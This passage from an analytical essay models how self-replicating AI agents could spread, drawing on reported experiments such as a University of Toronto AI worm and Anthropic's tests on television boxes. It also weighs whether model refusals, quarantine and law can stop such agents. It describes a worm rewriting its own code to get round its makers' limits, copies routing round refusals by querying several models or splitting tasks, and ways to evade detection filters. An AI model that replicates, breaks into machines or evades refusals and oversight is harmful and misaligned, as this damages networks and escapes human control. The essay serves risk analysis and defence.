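| R | Chance of dying out from 1 copy | Chance of dying out from 10 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Certain | Certain |
| 1.1 | 91% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 2% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.1% |
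| 3 | 33% | Under 0.01% |

A single accidental escape is therefore much more likely to die out by chance than a deliberate builder's effort, because the builder can release ten copies or try again after a failure. The table assumes that the copies fail independently. A patch for a flaw they all relied on would affect all the copies and their descendants at once, so the true chance of dying out is higher than the table shows.

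The same two quantities give the speed of growth. Each copy adds 1/T copies a day, and the population loses a share 1/L of its members a day, so

doubling time = 0.69 / (1/T − 1/L) = 0.69 × T × R / (R − 1)

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. If a copy takes two days to make and R is 3, the population doubles about every two days. If R is only 1.1, it takes 15 days. The formula treats copies as finishing at random moments. If every copy took exactly *T* and none were lost, the population would double once every *T*.

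### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

Air and colleagues measured copying times of 30 to 60 minutes. In Palisade's simulator, which projects growth from those times, one copy would become about 13,000 in 12 hours if the supply of targets were unlimited, doubling about every 53 minutes.

Ordinary detection would be far too slow to stop this. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a report by the security company Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite. A copy that lasted ten days and reproduced every hour would have an R of 240.

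The weak assumption is that the supply of suitable machines is unlimited. If the internet held 1,000 of them, a population that kept doubling every 53 minutes would fill them all in about nine hours. Growth would slow well before then, because more attempts would land on machines that already had a copy. Once copies occupied half the suitable machines, R would be half its starting value.

Air and colleagues concede that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable graphics processors, and their agents never had to search for one. Suppose an agent spends an hour on each machine it tries and succeeds on a third of the suitable ones, which was Qwen3.6-27B's success rate in the Palisade tests when it didn't refuse. If the agent lasts ten days, it can try 240 machines, and R is above 1 if more than one machine in 80 is suitable. If defenders find it within a day, it can try at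 most 24, and more than one in eight must be suitable. Air and colleagues don't report a measured proportion.

Moving the weights also takes time. The largest Qwen model in the study, at 119 gigabytes, would take about 16 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second, but more than 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Defenders could look for such transfers, network scanning, unusual use of graphics processors and new programs serving a model. But the Palisade agents used several transfer methods and set up each copy differently, so a rule that detects one copy might miss the next. Hintze, however, expects that today's large models need too much computing to spread unnoticed.

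### The University of Toronto worm

A worm doesn't need a graphics processor on every machine it infects. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that ran its model on a few captured machines and shared it with the rest. The researchers built it at the University of Toronto and released it in an isolated, simulated company network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices.

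The researchers had planted at least one flaw on every machine, some of them published software flaws and others careless settings. The worm started on one machine and was given no information about the rest of the network or its flaws. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, and nobody intervened.

On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest line of copies reached seven generations, and the average was 5.1.

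When the worm captured a machine with a good enough graphics processor, it installed the language model there. On weaker machines, it installed only the harness, which sent queries to a captured machine that had the model. If that machine became unavailable, another one with the model replaced it. At the start of each run, the model ran on machines outside the network, which represented machines the worm had captured earlier.

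This design combines the two kinds of replicator. Most copies are small and call a model over the network, as an API-based replicator does, but no company hosts that model or can cut off access to it. A shortage of graphics processors would matter less to such a worm, because one good machine could run the model for copies on many cameras and old office computers.

The worm used an open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single data-centre processor. The researchers did not fine-tune the model, and whatever refusal training it had did not prevent the worm from spreading. The harness compensated for many of the model's weaknesses by splitting each attack into phases, recording what had already failed, and supplying technical details when the model needed them. The worm occasionally rewrote its own code to get around a limit its makers had set.

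Guan and colleagues describe each agent's attacks as fragile. The worm succeeded because there were many agents, and they could keep returning to a difficult machine until an attack worked. R can therefore exceed 1 even with a low success rate per attempt, if copies live long enough to make many attempts.

The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half the network, according to the Q&A that Guan and colleagues published with the paper. That is four doublings, or one about every 30 hours. Ordinary worms spread faster because they run fixed code, while this one made hundreds of calls to its model for each target. In 2017, for example, WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days, but it relied on a fixed set of flaws, so patching them protected a machine. The Toronto worm could try whatever flaw it found, including three that became public only in 2026.

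The 62% figure does not predict what would happen in a real company, because every machine in the test was vulnerable and could reach the others, and none ran software to detect or block attacks. Even so, more than a third of the machines had no copy of the worm after a week. Guan and colleagues say that even basic separation between parts of a network would substantially limit the worm. They deliberately gave it no ability to hide, and it left consistent traces, such as reusing the same stolen logins across machines.

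### Anthropic's television boxes

Household devices are easier targets than company servers, but it was unclear whether these devices could run a useful model. William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic investigated this in "AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter", published on 12 October 2026. Their results come from separate experiments, which Tom's Hardware describes in detail in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

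One experiment tested whether cheap devices could run a capable model together. The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each and split Gemma4-26B-A4B, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, among them. Each box held two of the model's layers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 130-token reply (roughly 100 words) would take more than five minutes.

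Another experiment tested whether a small model could get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters, succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware, including Apple computers, a gaming PC and specialised Google and AMD processors. The experiment did not test whether it could break into the machines, because it already had access to them.

Zhou and Freeman tested spreading on eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. They started an agent on one device and measured how many it reached. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model they tested could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it.

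Each device in the experiment had a debugging port open with no password, which made breaking in trivial, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so instead of copying itself, it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, on each device. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread.

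According to the researchers quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune, the smallest model that can carry out the whole sequence (the "floor") is still larger than the largest model that cheap devices can run (the "ceiling"). A small weight-based replicator on household devices becomes possible only when the floor drops below the ceiling.

Even then, replication would be slow. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that, at the speed of the television boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would take 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on a new device, and Gemma would take 71 to 150 hours. Nairametrics' *Anthropic warns AI could self-replicate on smart TVs, ovens within months* (2026) gives an overall estimate of one to two days to spread to another host.

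### The forecast for the end of 2026

Anthropic expected the minimum model size needed for self-replication to fall quickly. Its researchers extrapolated the historical rate of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and projected that models with about 30 billion parameters would reach the necessary level by the end of 2026. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, they expected small weight-based replicators to follow soon after.

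A model could reach that score without anyone having a working replicator. The index measures general ability, and the necessary level comes from a test with the security removed. A better model also would not make the television boxes faster, although more efficient software might.

By May, Palisade's Qwen3.6-27B, a small model, had already broken into three machines in a row and installed itself on each, whereas Anthropic's small models struggled to finish an easier break-in. The set-up may explain the difference, because the Palisade agents worked on servers with data-centre processors and a second agent handled the copying. General ability alone is therefore a poor guide to when a small model can replicate, since the hardware and harness can shift the date by months. But by December nobody had confirmed a self-sustaining replicator outside a laboratory, on household devices or on servers.

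### What two botnets show about scale and clean-up

There are certainly enough badly protected devices. The Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million, mostly Android television boxes, with ordinary malware. Anthropic calculated that if each group of 15 boxes ran one copy of the Gemma model, a fleet that size could run about 133,000 copies, but their combined output would match only about 40 H100s, the Nvidia processors common in data centres. Renting 40 H100s would cost $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give, but the rental company could cut off access, which it couldn't do with a botnet.

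Tom's Hardware calculates that setting up two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agent time, even at 28 hours each. Because the agents would work at the same time, the elapsed time could be much shorter. A population that started from one device and doubled every two days would reach two million in six weeks if it never lost a copy or ran short of targets.

A released replicator would also lose copies, though, and Mirai, an older botnet that took over home routers and security cameras, gives some idea of how fast. When an internet provider quarantined infected customers, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when customers received no notice, according to study figures reported by La Nouvelle Tribune. If infections disappear at a steady rate, the average infection lasted about 5.5 days with quarantine and 10.4 days without notice. Dividing these lifetimes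 by the time a replicator needs to make each copy gives a rough R.

| Time to make one copy | R with quarantine | R without notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (the slower Palisade figure) | 133 | 249 |
| 1 day | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| 2 days | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 150 hours (Gemma's slowest set-up) | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The calculation leaves out the search for targets. It assumes that an AI replicator would be as easy to remove as Mirai was, and that every provider starts quarantine as soon as a device is infected. With these simplifications, a quarantine could wipe out the slowest replicator in the table but not one that copies itself every day or two. For the faster ones, defenders would also have to reduce the supply of targets, for example by closing open ports and replacing default passwords.

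A model divided among 15 boxes would also stop working if it lost any one of them, unless a spare could take over that box's layers. If each box lasts an average of 5.5 days, the group loses its first box after about nine hours, but Gemma would need at least 71 hours to set up a replacement. The group would therefore need a large reserve of devices just to survive a clean-up, before it could make any copies.

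Removing 92% of infections from a botnet the size of Kimwolf would still leave 160,000 infected devices. People search hardest for malware that causes trouble, so a few hundred copies running quietly on forgotten machines might last for years. If the copies multiplied or started attacking hospitals, defenders would put in more effort and the average lifetime of a copy would fall. A replicator could therefore persist at a low level, with R close to 1, without becoming a major outbreak.

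### What the sceptics dispute

Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, thinks Anthropic made too much of its results. *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026), an article in the conservative American outlet Townhall, quotes his objections. He points out that the network was a simulation with ports deliberately left open, and that the capable model ran on separate servers. He calls it interesting engineering, but not yet evidence that AI worms are spreading in the real world. The article adds that the television boxes and the spreading experiment were unrelated, so the alarming scenario joins two results that nobody has combined.

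Shwartz Ziv works for a competitor, but his description of the experiments is accurate, and the researchers concede much of it. "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," they write, as quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*. They disagree with him about how much the separate steps show. The objection that nobody has combined these steps is correct for household devices but not for servers, where the Palisade and Toronto agents both went from the break-in to a running copy, though nobody was trying to stop them.

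Tom's Hardware questions whether a replicator needs a language model at all. Conventional malware can start running on a new machine within seconds and reach tens of thousands of victims in minutes. A replicator that sends gigabytes of weights and keeps 15 machines in constant contact would be very easy to detect because of the traffic it would create.

The main advantage of a model is that it can deal with a device its makers never planned for. Anthropic's researchers also point out that a replicator need not put weights on every device, could download them from a public site, and could use better hardware when it found some. Tom's Hardware suggests a hybrid in which ordinary code does the routine copying and the agent uses a model only when something unexpected happens. This seems the most plausible design for a lasting replicator. It would cut the time per copy on familiar devices from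 days to perhaps minutes, and most copies would produce little unusual traffic that could reveal them.

Zhou and Freeman argue that slow replicators would also be a warning of faster ones that could break into better-protected machines or steal API keys. They recommend making systems harder to infect and preparing for a world in which replicators "are here to stay", as NDTV quotes them. They did not measure how long a copy would survive, so their evidence supports the first recommendation better than the second.

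### Would the copies evolve?

A population that lasts could also change, but probably not through its weights, because selection needs variation and exact copies have none. Hintze's tiny models, which had about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, evolved when he retrained them in every generation, improving under selection and adapting to narrow tasks. But selection also tends to lower mutation rates, because most mutations with any effect are harmful. A language model, unlike any organism, can lower its own rate to zero by copying its weights exactly.

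This kind of reproduction takes too much computing to be practical for large models. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models, train an offspring on text the parent had generated. The offspring learned the reproduction instructions almost perfectly but acquired only part of its parent's knowledge. The training took billions of tokens and days of computing on graphics processors. Generating one billion tokens at the speed of Anthropic's television boxes would take about 80 years.

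Hintze discusses a cheaper method but did not test it. A model could copy its weights exactly, then fine-tune the copy on a collection of text that it inherits and varies. Since fine-tuning can cost as little as tens of dollars, this looks like the most realistic way for a capable replicator's weights to start changing, though it would still need far more computing than editing a text file.

An agent's instructions, notes and code can vary between copies without any training. Each new copy of the Toronto worm received its parent's list of remaining targets, and the copies shared the passwords they found. Most of this information was shared among the copies, so it was not a difference that a single lineage could pass on. The worm also sometimes rewrote its own code, which is closer to mutation if later copies inherited the changes.

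Selection also needs enough generations to spread such changes. Suppose one copy in 100 has an altered instruction that raises its R by 10%. If generations stay the same length, the altered copies' descendants would need about 48 generations to become half the population, which is more than three months at two days per generation. A change that doubled R would need only about seven generations, or two weeks. The longest line in the Toronto experiment had seven generations, and Palisade's had three.

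Defenders could create an advantage of that size by accident. Every copy of the Toronto prototype left similar traces, so a filter that recognised those traces might remove the whole population. If one copy in a larger population happened to log in differently, the same filter would miss it, remove its competitors and leave it with all the remaining machines.

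## If one willing person is enough, what do refusals still achieve?

Even if refusals led thousands of people to give up on building a self-replicating agent, one person who got around them could still start a population. Whether refusals are still useful depends on how many people try, how likely each is to succeed, and how defenders use the time before the first success.

### One success among many attempts

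Suppose *N* people try to release a replicator in a given year, and each has a chance *p* of starting a line that lasts. If their attempts are independent, the earlier formula for repeated runs also gives the chance that at least one person succeeds:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The product Np is the expected number of successes per year. If the attempts are spread evenly over time, the average wait for the first success is 1/(Np) years. With 10,000 people trying, the results are:

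| Each person's chance of success | Expected successes per year | Chance of at least one within a year | Average wait for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | Nearly 100% | 5 weeks |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 63% | 1 year |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 10% | 10 years |

These numbers are invented to show when refusals matter, because nobody knows how many people are trying or how often they would succeed. If refusals make every attempt ten times less likely to work, and ten successes a year would otherwise be expected, the chance of at least one within the year is still 63%. If only one would otherwise be expected, the chance drops from 63% to 10%. Refusals can therefore prevent a release in a given year only if they leave the expected number of successes near or below one, and otherwise they only delay it.

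Even if the expected wait for a success is long, at least one becomes likely over time. At 0.1 expected successes per year, the chance of at least one is 63% over ten years and 95% over thirty.

Better models would shorten the wait for a first success. Suppose the expected number of successes per year doubles every year. Starting from a rate of one a year, there is an even chance of a first success within about seven months. Starting from 0.1 a year, it takes about two and a half years to reach an even chance, compared with nearly seven if the rate stayed the same. The tenfold reduction therefore delays that point by about two years. At that pace, it could never cause a delay of more than 3.3 years, which is how long the rate takes to grow tenfold.

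The formula also assumes that builders succeed or fail independently, but they use the same models and copy each other's code. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no current model is good enough and everyone fails, and a 50% chance that each of the 10,000 people has a 0.0002 chance of success. The average chance per person is still 0.0001, but the chance of at least one success is 43% instead of 63%. But once somebody succeeds and publishes the method, everyone else's chances go up.

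### How much does it help to have fewer willing people?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers technologies that would let a small group devastate civilisation. He assumes that some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would do so even if they would suffer greatly for it. He estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%.

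The estimate is so low because nobody knows how many willing people a future technology would require. It might take one person or several hundred, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of willing people reduces it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10% of a range three orders wide and 5% of a range six orders wide. Bostrom and van der Merwe write in *How vulnerable is the world?* that halving the group would not halve the risk, because in many cases one person could cause the devastation alone.

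The same reasoning applies to replicators. Suppose the expected number of successes per year could be anywhere from a thousandth to a thousand, with each order of magnitude equally likely. The chance of at least one success is then about 54%. Halving the expected number lowers that chance to 49%, a tenfold cut lowers it to 38%, and a hundredfold cut lowers it to 21%. A large reduction is therefore worth having even though it guarantees nothing, while a small one achieves little. The objection that one person is enough seems decisive only if we already know that the expected number is large.

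Bostrom's theory also fits replicators badly because it concerns much greater harm. He sets the bar for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts harm on the scale of computer viruses, which would be a serious nuisance. It gives the example of Emotet, a malware operation that police from eight countries broke up in 2021 and that was spreading again within a year.

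The motives also differ. Bostrom's residual consists of people who would knowingly destroy civilisation, whereas Sigil Wen wants his Automaton agents to thrive and be useful. But a single release could be enough for a replicator to spread widely, just as one release of the engineered pathogen in Bostrom's paper can kill billions. His example of easily made nuclear bombs, by contrast, would require hundreds of people to destroy a city each. A replicator could spread widely from one release only if its reproduction number, R, is above 1 outside the laboratory, which nobody has shown.

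A reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts the trend that makes such scenarios seem urgent. Its author has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs or computers. For replication, there is now a short series on capability, but none on damage. In tests by Air and colleagues, the success rate of Anthropic's best model, excluding refusals, rose from 6% for the May 2025 release to 81% for the February 2026 release.

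### Who gives up after a refusal?

Refusals barely change *p* for a determined builder. In the earlier calculation, they added at most about $200 to the cost of getting one copy from Qwen3.5-122B. Their main effect is probably on *N*, because some people will drop the idea when the model refuses.

How much refusals help depends on who gives up. Suppose 10,000 people are tempted to release a self-replicating agent, and 9,900 of them give up at the first refusal. If everyone had the same one-in-10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one release would fall from 63% to 1%. But the people who carry on are probably more skilled than those who give up. If each of the remaining 100 had a one-in-100 chance, and everyone else still had a one-in-10,000 chance, refusals would reduce the chance of a release only from 86% to 63%.

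Nobody has measured how many would-be builders a refusal turns away. The 18,000 agents registered with Automaton within about a week suggest that casual interest is common, but the people running them had a ready-made program whose creator wanted the agents to copy themselves. Someone who uses such a program may never encounter a refusal, because its maker can test beforehand which models and wording avoid one.

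Refusals, and the broader disposition behind them, should work better against accidents. An agent might start copying itself because its owner gave it a vague goal, such as keeping a service running at all costs. The owner has not searched for a model that will replicate, so each developer's training helps in proportion to how many people use its model. Suppose a million agents are running, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of accidentally starting a lasting line of copies. Training that makes this ten times less likely would lower the chance of at least one such accident that year from 63% to 10%.

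However, deliberate builders limit the benefit. If they and accidents each caused an average of one lasting release a year, the chance of at least one in a given year would be 86%. Preventing nine-tenths of the accidental releases would lower it to 67%, and preventing all of them would lower it only to 63%.

### Builders who mean well

Some careful, well-meaning builders think a replicator would do good, and they may be wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this is dangerous even when everyone involved wants the common good.

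In their model, several people can each take an action that affects everyone. Each person estimates the action's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the action is harmful, and its true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error. Each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. This is the same formula as for builders above, with *p* as the chance that a person misjudges the action.

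One of their examples is a real case of self-replication. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but only one had to think it was a good idea. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share their evidence, defer to a law or a vote, or require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. Under the paper's assumptions, if four people are able to act, each should hold back unless the action looks at least one standard deviation better than neutral. A model that explains its refusal might help a little by raising an objection the builder had not considered. But according to *Personality Self-Replicators*, Vitalik Buterin had already tried to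 explain the danger to Automaton's builder, "sadly to no avail".

The theory does not fit criminals, who know that their actions will harm others. It also fits Moloch Research poorly, since the group said it was there to break the rules. Better evidence will not dissuade someone who does not care about the common good. The theory also does not cover ability, which refusals try to limit. It applies to people who can already carry out the action and only have to decide whether they should.

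*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the policy conclusion, noting that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have objected. They also suggest that people may remember the successes of such rebels better than the failures. The defence of acting alone is weaker for replicators, because a builder who is wrong may be unable to recall the copies, and Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is worse when an action is irreversible.

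### The least reluctant model

A builder also gets to choose among models. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, describes public goods for which the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets. A chain, for example, is only as strong as its weakest link. Hirshleifer (1985) writes the rule as

X = min xᵢ

where *xᵢ* is what member *i* contributes and *X* is what the whole community receives. If *xᵢ* is the difficulty of getting model *i* to build a replicator, *X* is the difficulty of using the easiest one. Nine companies could train their models to refuse 99 times out of 100, and a builder who used a tenth company's fully compliant model would not notice.

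A model that is willing to copy itself may not be able to. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, the most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, was the most likely to produce a copy, although some weaker models refused less often.

More refusals from Opus 4.6 would therefore have made a builder's work harder, but only until another model was just as useful. Qwen3.6-27B made a copy in 33% of the runs it did not refuse, and a builder can remove its refusals. If Opus 4.6 had refused about 59% of runs at random, it would have been no more useful than Qwen without refusals. Refusing more often than that, even every time, would have achieved almost nothing further, because a sensible builder would already have switched to Qwen.

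Hirshleifer found that people tend to undersupply a weakest-link good less than an ordinary public good, because the others cannot make up for a member who slacks, and that member loses along with everyone else. This result probably does not carry over to AI companies. A developer that publishes a compliant model gains customers and reputation, while strangers suffer most of the harm from a replicator. The developer also cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Protection therefore depends on whichever capable model refuses least, out of all those ever published, and a company cannot raise that minimum by starting to train its own models to refuse today.

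Economists also study a less strict case, the "weaker-link" good, in which the smallest contribution counts most but the others count too. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) includes computer viruses among its examples. The situation after a replicator is released is closer to this case. If a provider blocks the model that an API-based replicator has been using, the copies need another one, and each additional model that refuses leaves them fewer options.

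### When every copy has to comply

Refusals can also stop a line after its release, as in the earlier example of copies that refused 62% of the time. In general, if a share *q* of copies running on unmodified models refuses and the rest reproduce as before, the reproduction number falls from R to

R(1 − q)

This is below 1, so the line eventually dies out, when

q > 1 − 1/R

Epidemiologists use the same formula for the share of a population that must be immune to stop a disease from spreading. If R would otherwise be 2, more than half of the copies must refuse. If R is 3, more than two-thirds must, and if it is 10, more than 90%. A copy that lasted ten days and reproduced every hour, as in the earlier example with unlimited targets, would have an R of 240, so more than 99.5% of copies would have to refuse.

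Current models can refuse often enough to stop a slow replicator. GPT-5.4 refused 56% of the time in the Palisade tests. That rate would stop any line of copies with an R below about 2.3. Partial refusal could therefore wipe out a whole population, even though each copy might well comply.

But the formula assumes that refusals occur at random among copies. If the builder starts with a model that never refuses, *q* is zero and R doesn't change. Even a builder who gives most of the copies a model that refuses can succeed if each copy passes its model on to the next.

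Suppose a builder releases 100 copies with an R of 3 before refusals. Ninety of them use a model that refuses 90% of the time, so their R is 0.3. The other ten use a model that never refuses. Overall, 81% of the first copies refuse, well above the two-thirds the formula requires.

| Generation | Copies using the model that refuses | Copies using the model that complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
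| Start | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 27 | 30 | 57 |
| 2 | 8 | 90 | 98 |
| 3 | 2 | 270 | 272 |

The population nearly halves in the first generation, but refusals don't limit its growth after that, because nearly all the remaining copies use the compliant model. Anyone who measured only the first generation would conclude that refusals were working. The compliant model becomes dominant because the copies that refuse leave few descendants, not because the replicator becomes more persuasive or any model changes its behaviour.

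A replicator can also get round refusals without inheriting a model that complies, by asking several models. Suppose its R would be 3 without refusals, and every model it can reach refuses 80% of the time, independently of the others. If each copy asks one model, R is 0.6 and the line dies out. If each copy asks a second model whenever the first refuses, both refuse 64% of the time, and R rises to 1.08. With five models to ask, R is about 2.

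*Personality Self-Replicators* says that blocking by model providers would only partly work because of this freedom to switch. It adds that agents could disguise their purpose by splitting a task into requests that each look harmless. The critical share therefore matters most when few models are good enough to run a replicator and all of them refuse. That may be true for a while when a capability is new.

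### What a delay is worth

The most capable models are usually released first through an API. If those models refuse to help build replicators and their providers watch for misuse, a builder has to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. Refusals are necessary for this delay, because keeping the weights private would delay nobody if the company's own service built replicators on request.

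The size of the gap can determine whether a replicator survives. If copies make the same number of attempts in the same time, R is proportional to the success rate. Leaving out refusals, Opus 4.6 succeeded about 2.4 times as often as Qwen3.6-27B. In surroundings where a line using Qwen had an R of 0.6 and would die out, a line with Opus's success rate would have an R of about 1.5 and could grow. While that is the case, whether any replicator lasts could depend on how a few companies' models behave.

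The period may be short. Anthropic's models passed a 33% success rate at some point between the releases of November 2025 and February 2026, and an open-weight model had reached that rate by early May, so the lag on this task was about six months at most. There was hardly any lag behind OpenAI, whose GPT-5.4, released in March, also scored 33%. One laboratory's results on one easy target give only a rough idea of the lag.

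Refusals did little to preserve the gap in that experiment, because Opus 4.6 seldom refused. Refusals could cause a delay only if all the leading models reliably declined such requests.

Even a reliable delay would be temporary. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes restricting the most advanced models from restricting a fixed level of ability. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so only a few organisations can build them, but the cost of reproducing any given ability falls quickly. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Self-replication needs a fixed level of ability, so it too would become available to more people as costs fall.

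Nuclear weapons are the usual example of successful restriction. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, continuous investment and even military confrontation, and that it was partly enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. A downloaded model has no such bottleneck. In discussing weapons of mass destruction, the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* says that nobody can detect misuse of a model running on local hardware or enforce safety rules on it.

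Toner proposes using the delay instead of trying to make it permanent. She calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its general availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her suggestions for computer security include helping critical infrastructure operators rework their defences and putting the best available models into widely used defensive software before attackers have anything similar. She also supports tests that reveal dangerous abilities early and modest restrictions that lengthen the buffer.

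Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argue that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block useful applications along with harmful ones. They therefore want society to reduce the harm a given ability does once it has spread.

Delaying a replicator's release could prevent it from spreading if defenders use the time to prepare. Suppose a replicator released today would have an R of 2.5. If refusals postponed the release by two years, and in that time defenders learned to remove copies three times as fast, its R would be about 0.83 and it would die out, even though its builder had completed every step that refusals were meant to block. Bostrom argues more generally that the order in which technologies arrive matters even if all of them arrive eventually,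 because protection can come before the danger.

This depends on defenders doing the work, and six months is not long. Bostrom and van der Merwe warn that once a threat becomes clear, there may be too little time to negotiate and build countermeasures before they are needed, though they have in mind much more drastic measures, such as global surveillance. A manufacturer can close an open port in its next software update, but that won't protect an old television box that no longer receives updates.

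Toner, too, is cautious about her own proposal. She says that if AI advances very fast and several dangers arrive at once, she does not "particularly like our chances". She also notes that a new technique might suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. The University of Toronto worm shows how that could happen, because its harness made up for many weaknesses of a model from the previous year. A buffer expected to last until the next open-weight release could therefore end sooner.

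She also limits her argument to misuse by people, excluding loss of control over AI systems, with which society has no experience. A deliberately released replicator begins as misuse and can end up under nobody's control. Decades of experience with worms and botnets should help against an early, clumsy replicator, but that experience is a less reliable guide to a population of replicators that adapts to each countermeasure.

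### Could refusals make things worse?

Refusals might do harm by creating false confidence. A company could report that its model declines nearly every request to replicate, and a regulator might take this to mean that replicators are unlikely. But the refusal rate wouldn't apply to a modified model or a competitor's. The regulator also might not learn what the company's own model can do, unless the company reports refusals and ability separately.

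Refusals also hinder people who study replicators in order to stop them. Air and colleagues presented the task to the Claude and GPT models in seven ways, including as research and as a safety evaluation. GPT-5.4 still refused in more than half of the runs overall. It is reasonable for a model to refuse, because a criminal can also claim to be doing research. But Toner's plan relies on defenders using the best models before attackers have equally good ones, and every refused defensive task reduces that advantage.

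Refusals do limited harm to defenders. If a builder can get round a refusal for a few hundred dollars, so can a laboratory, and the Toronto team built its worm with an unmodified open-weight model. But defenders are more likely than builders to obey a provider's terms, and they cannot always switch to another model. For example, a team that wants to know whether the newest API model could run a replicator has to test that model.

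Refusals may also filter out careful builders and leave the least careful ones. Someone who worries about the consequences might stop when a model refuses, while someone who does not worry downloads a modified model. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar bias. People who think a project is a bad idea may never acquire the means to carry it out, so the people able to do it are disproportionately enthusiasts.

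Even if refusals stop only the careful people, that alone does not make refusals harmful. Suppose ten people would have released replicators, eight of them with spending limits and a way to switch the copies off, and refusals stop those eight. The two remaining releases are reckless, but they would have happened without refusals too. The world is worse off only if the careful releases would have done some good, for example by giving defenders an early and controllable specimen to study, which a laboratory can provide with much less risk.

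More seriously, refusals could lead some builders to release more dangerous agents. Fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests usually weakens its refusals in general. A builder might only want agents that earn money legally and copy themselves. Agents based on an ordinary model would still have some resistance to running scams or hacking hospitals, but if that model refuses to help and the builder switches to a modified one, the agents and all their later copies may have none. Whether this outweighs the releases that refusals prevent depends on how many builders would switch instead of giving up, which nobody has measured.

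## What can restrain the people who would build replicators?

A builder who switches to a modified model avoids refusals, but still needs computers and money, and can still go to prison. Courts, hosting companies, payment firms and internet providers can act against the builder or the copies, whatever model the agent uses. Their options depend largely on whether the replicator steals or rents its machines.

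### Criminal law

Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, whatever software is used. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, was one of the first people convicted under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for releasing a self-replicating worm in November 1988. He meant it to spread slowly and harmlessly, but a design mistake made it copy itself much faster than he expected, and thousands of machines crashed or slowed to a halt. Morris argued that he had never intended any damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because prosecutors only had to prove that he meant to get into the computers without permission.

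The same reasoning would apply to someone who released something like the University of Toronto worm only out of curiosity. British and European law lead to much the same result. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to anyone who makes a computer perform a function in order to gain access they know is unauthorised, so it should not matter that an agent chose the method. The Act also punishes reckless damage, and since 2015 the worst attacks have carried a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentional break-ins and to set a maximum sentence of at least three years when an attacker's tool damages or disrupts a significant number of systems.

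Intent is harder to prove if the builder only told the agent to earn money and copy itself, and one of its descendants later started breaking into servers. Morris chose his worm's methods of attack, but this builder might not even know that an attack had happened.

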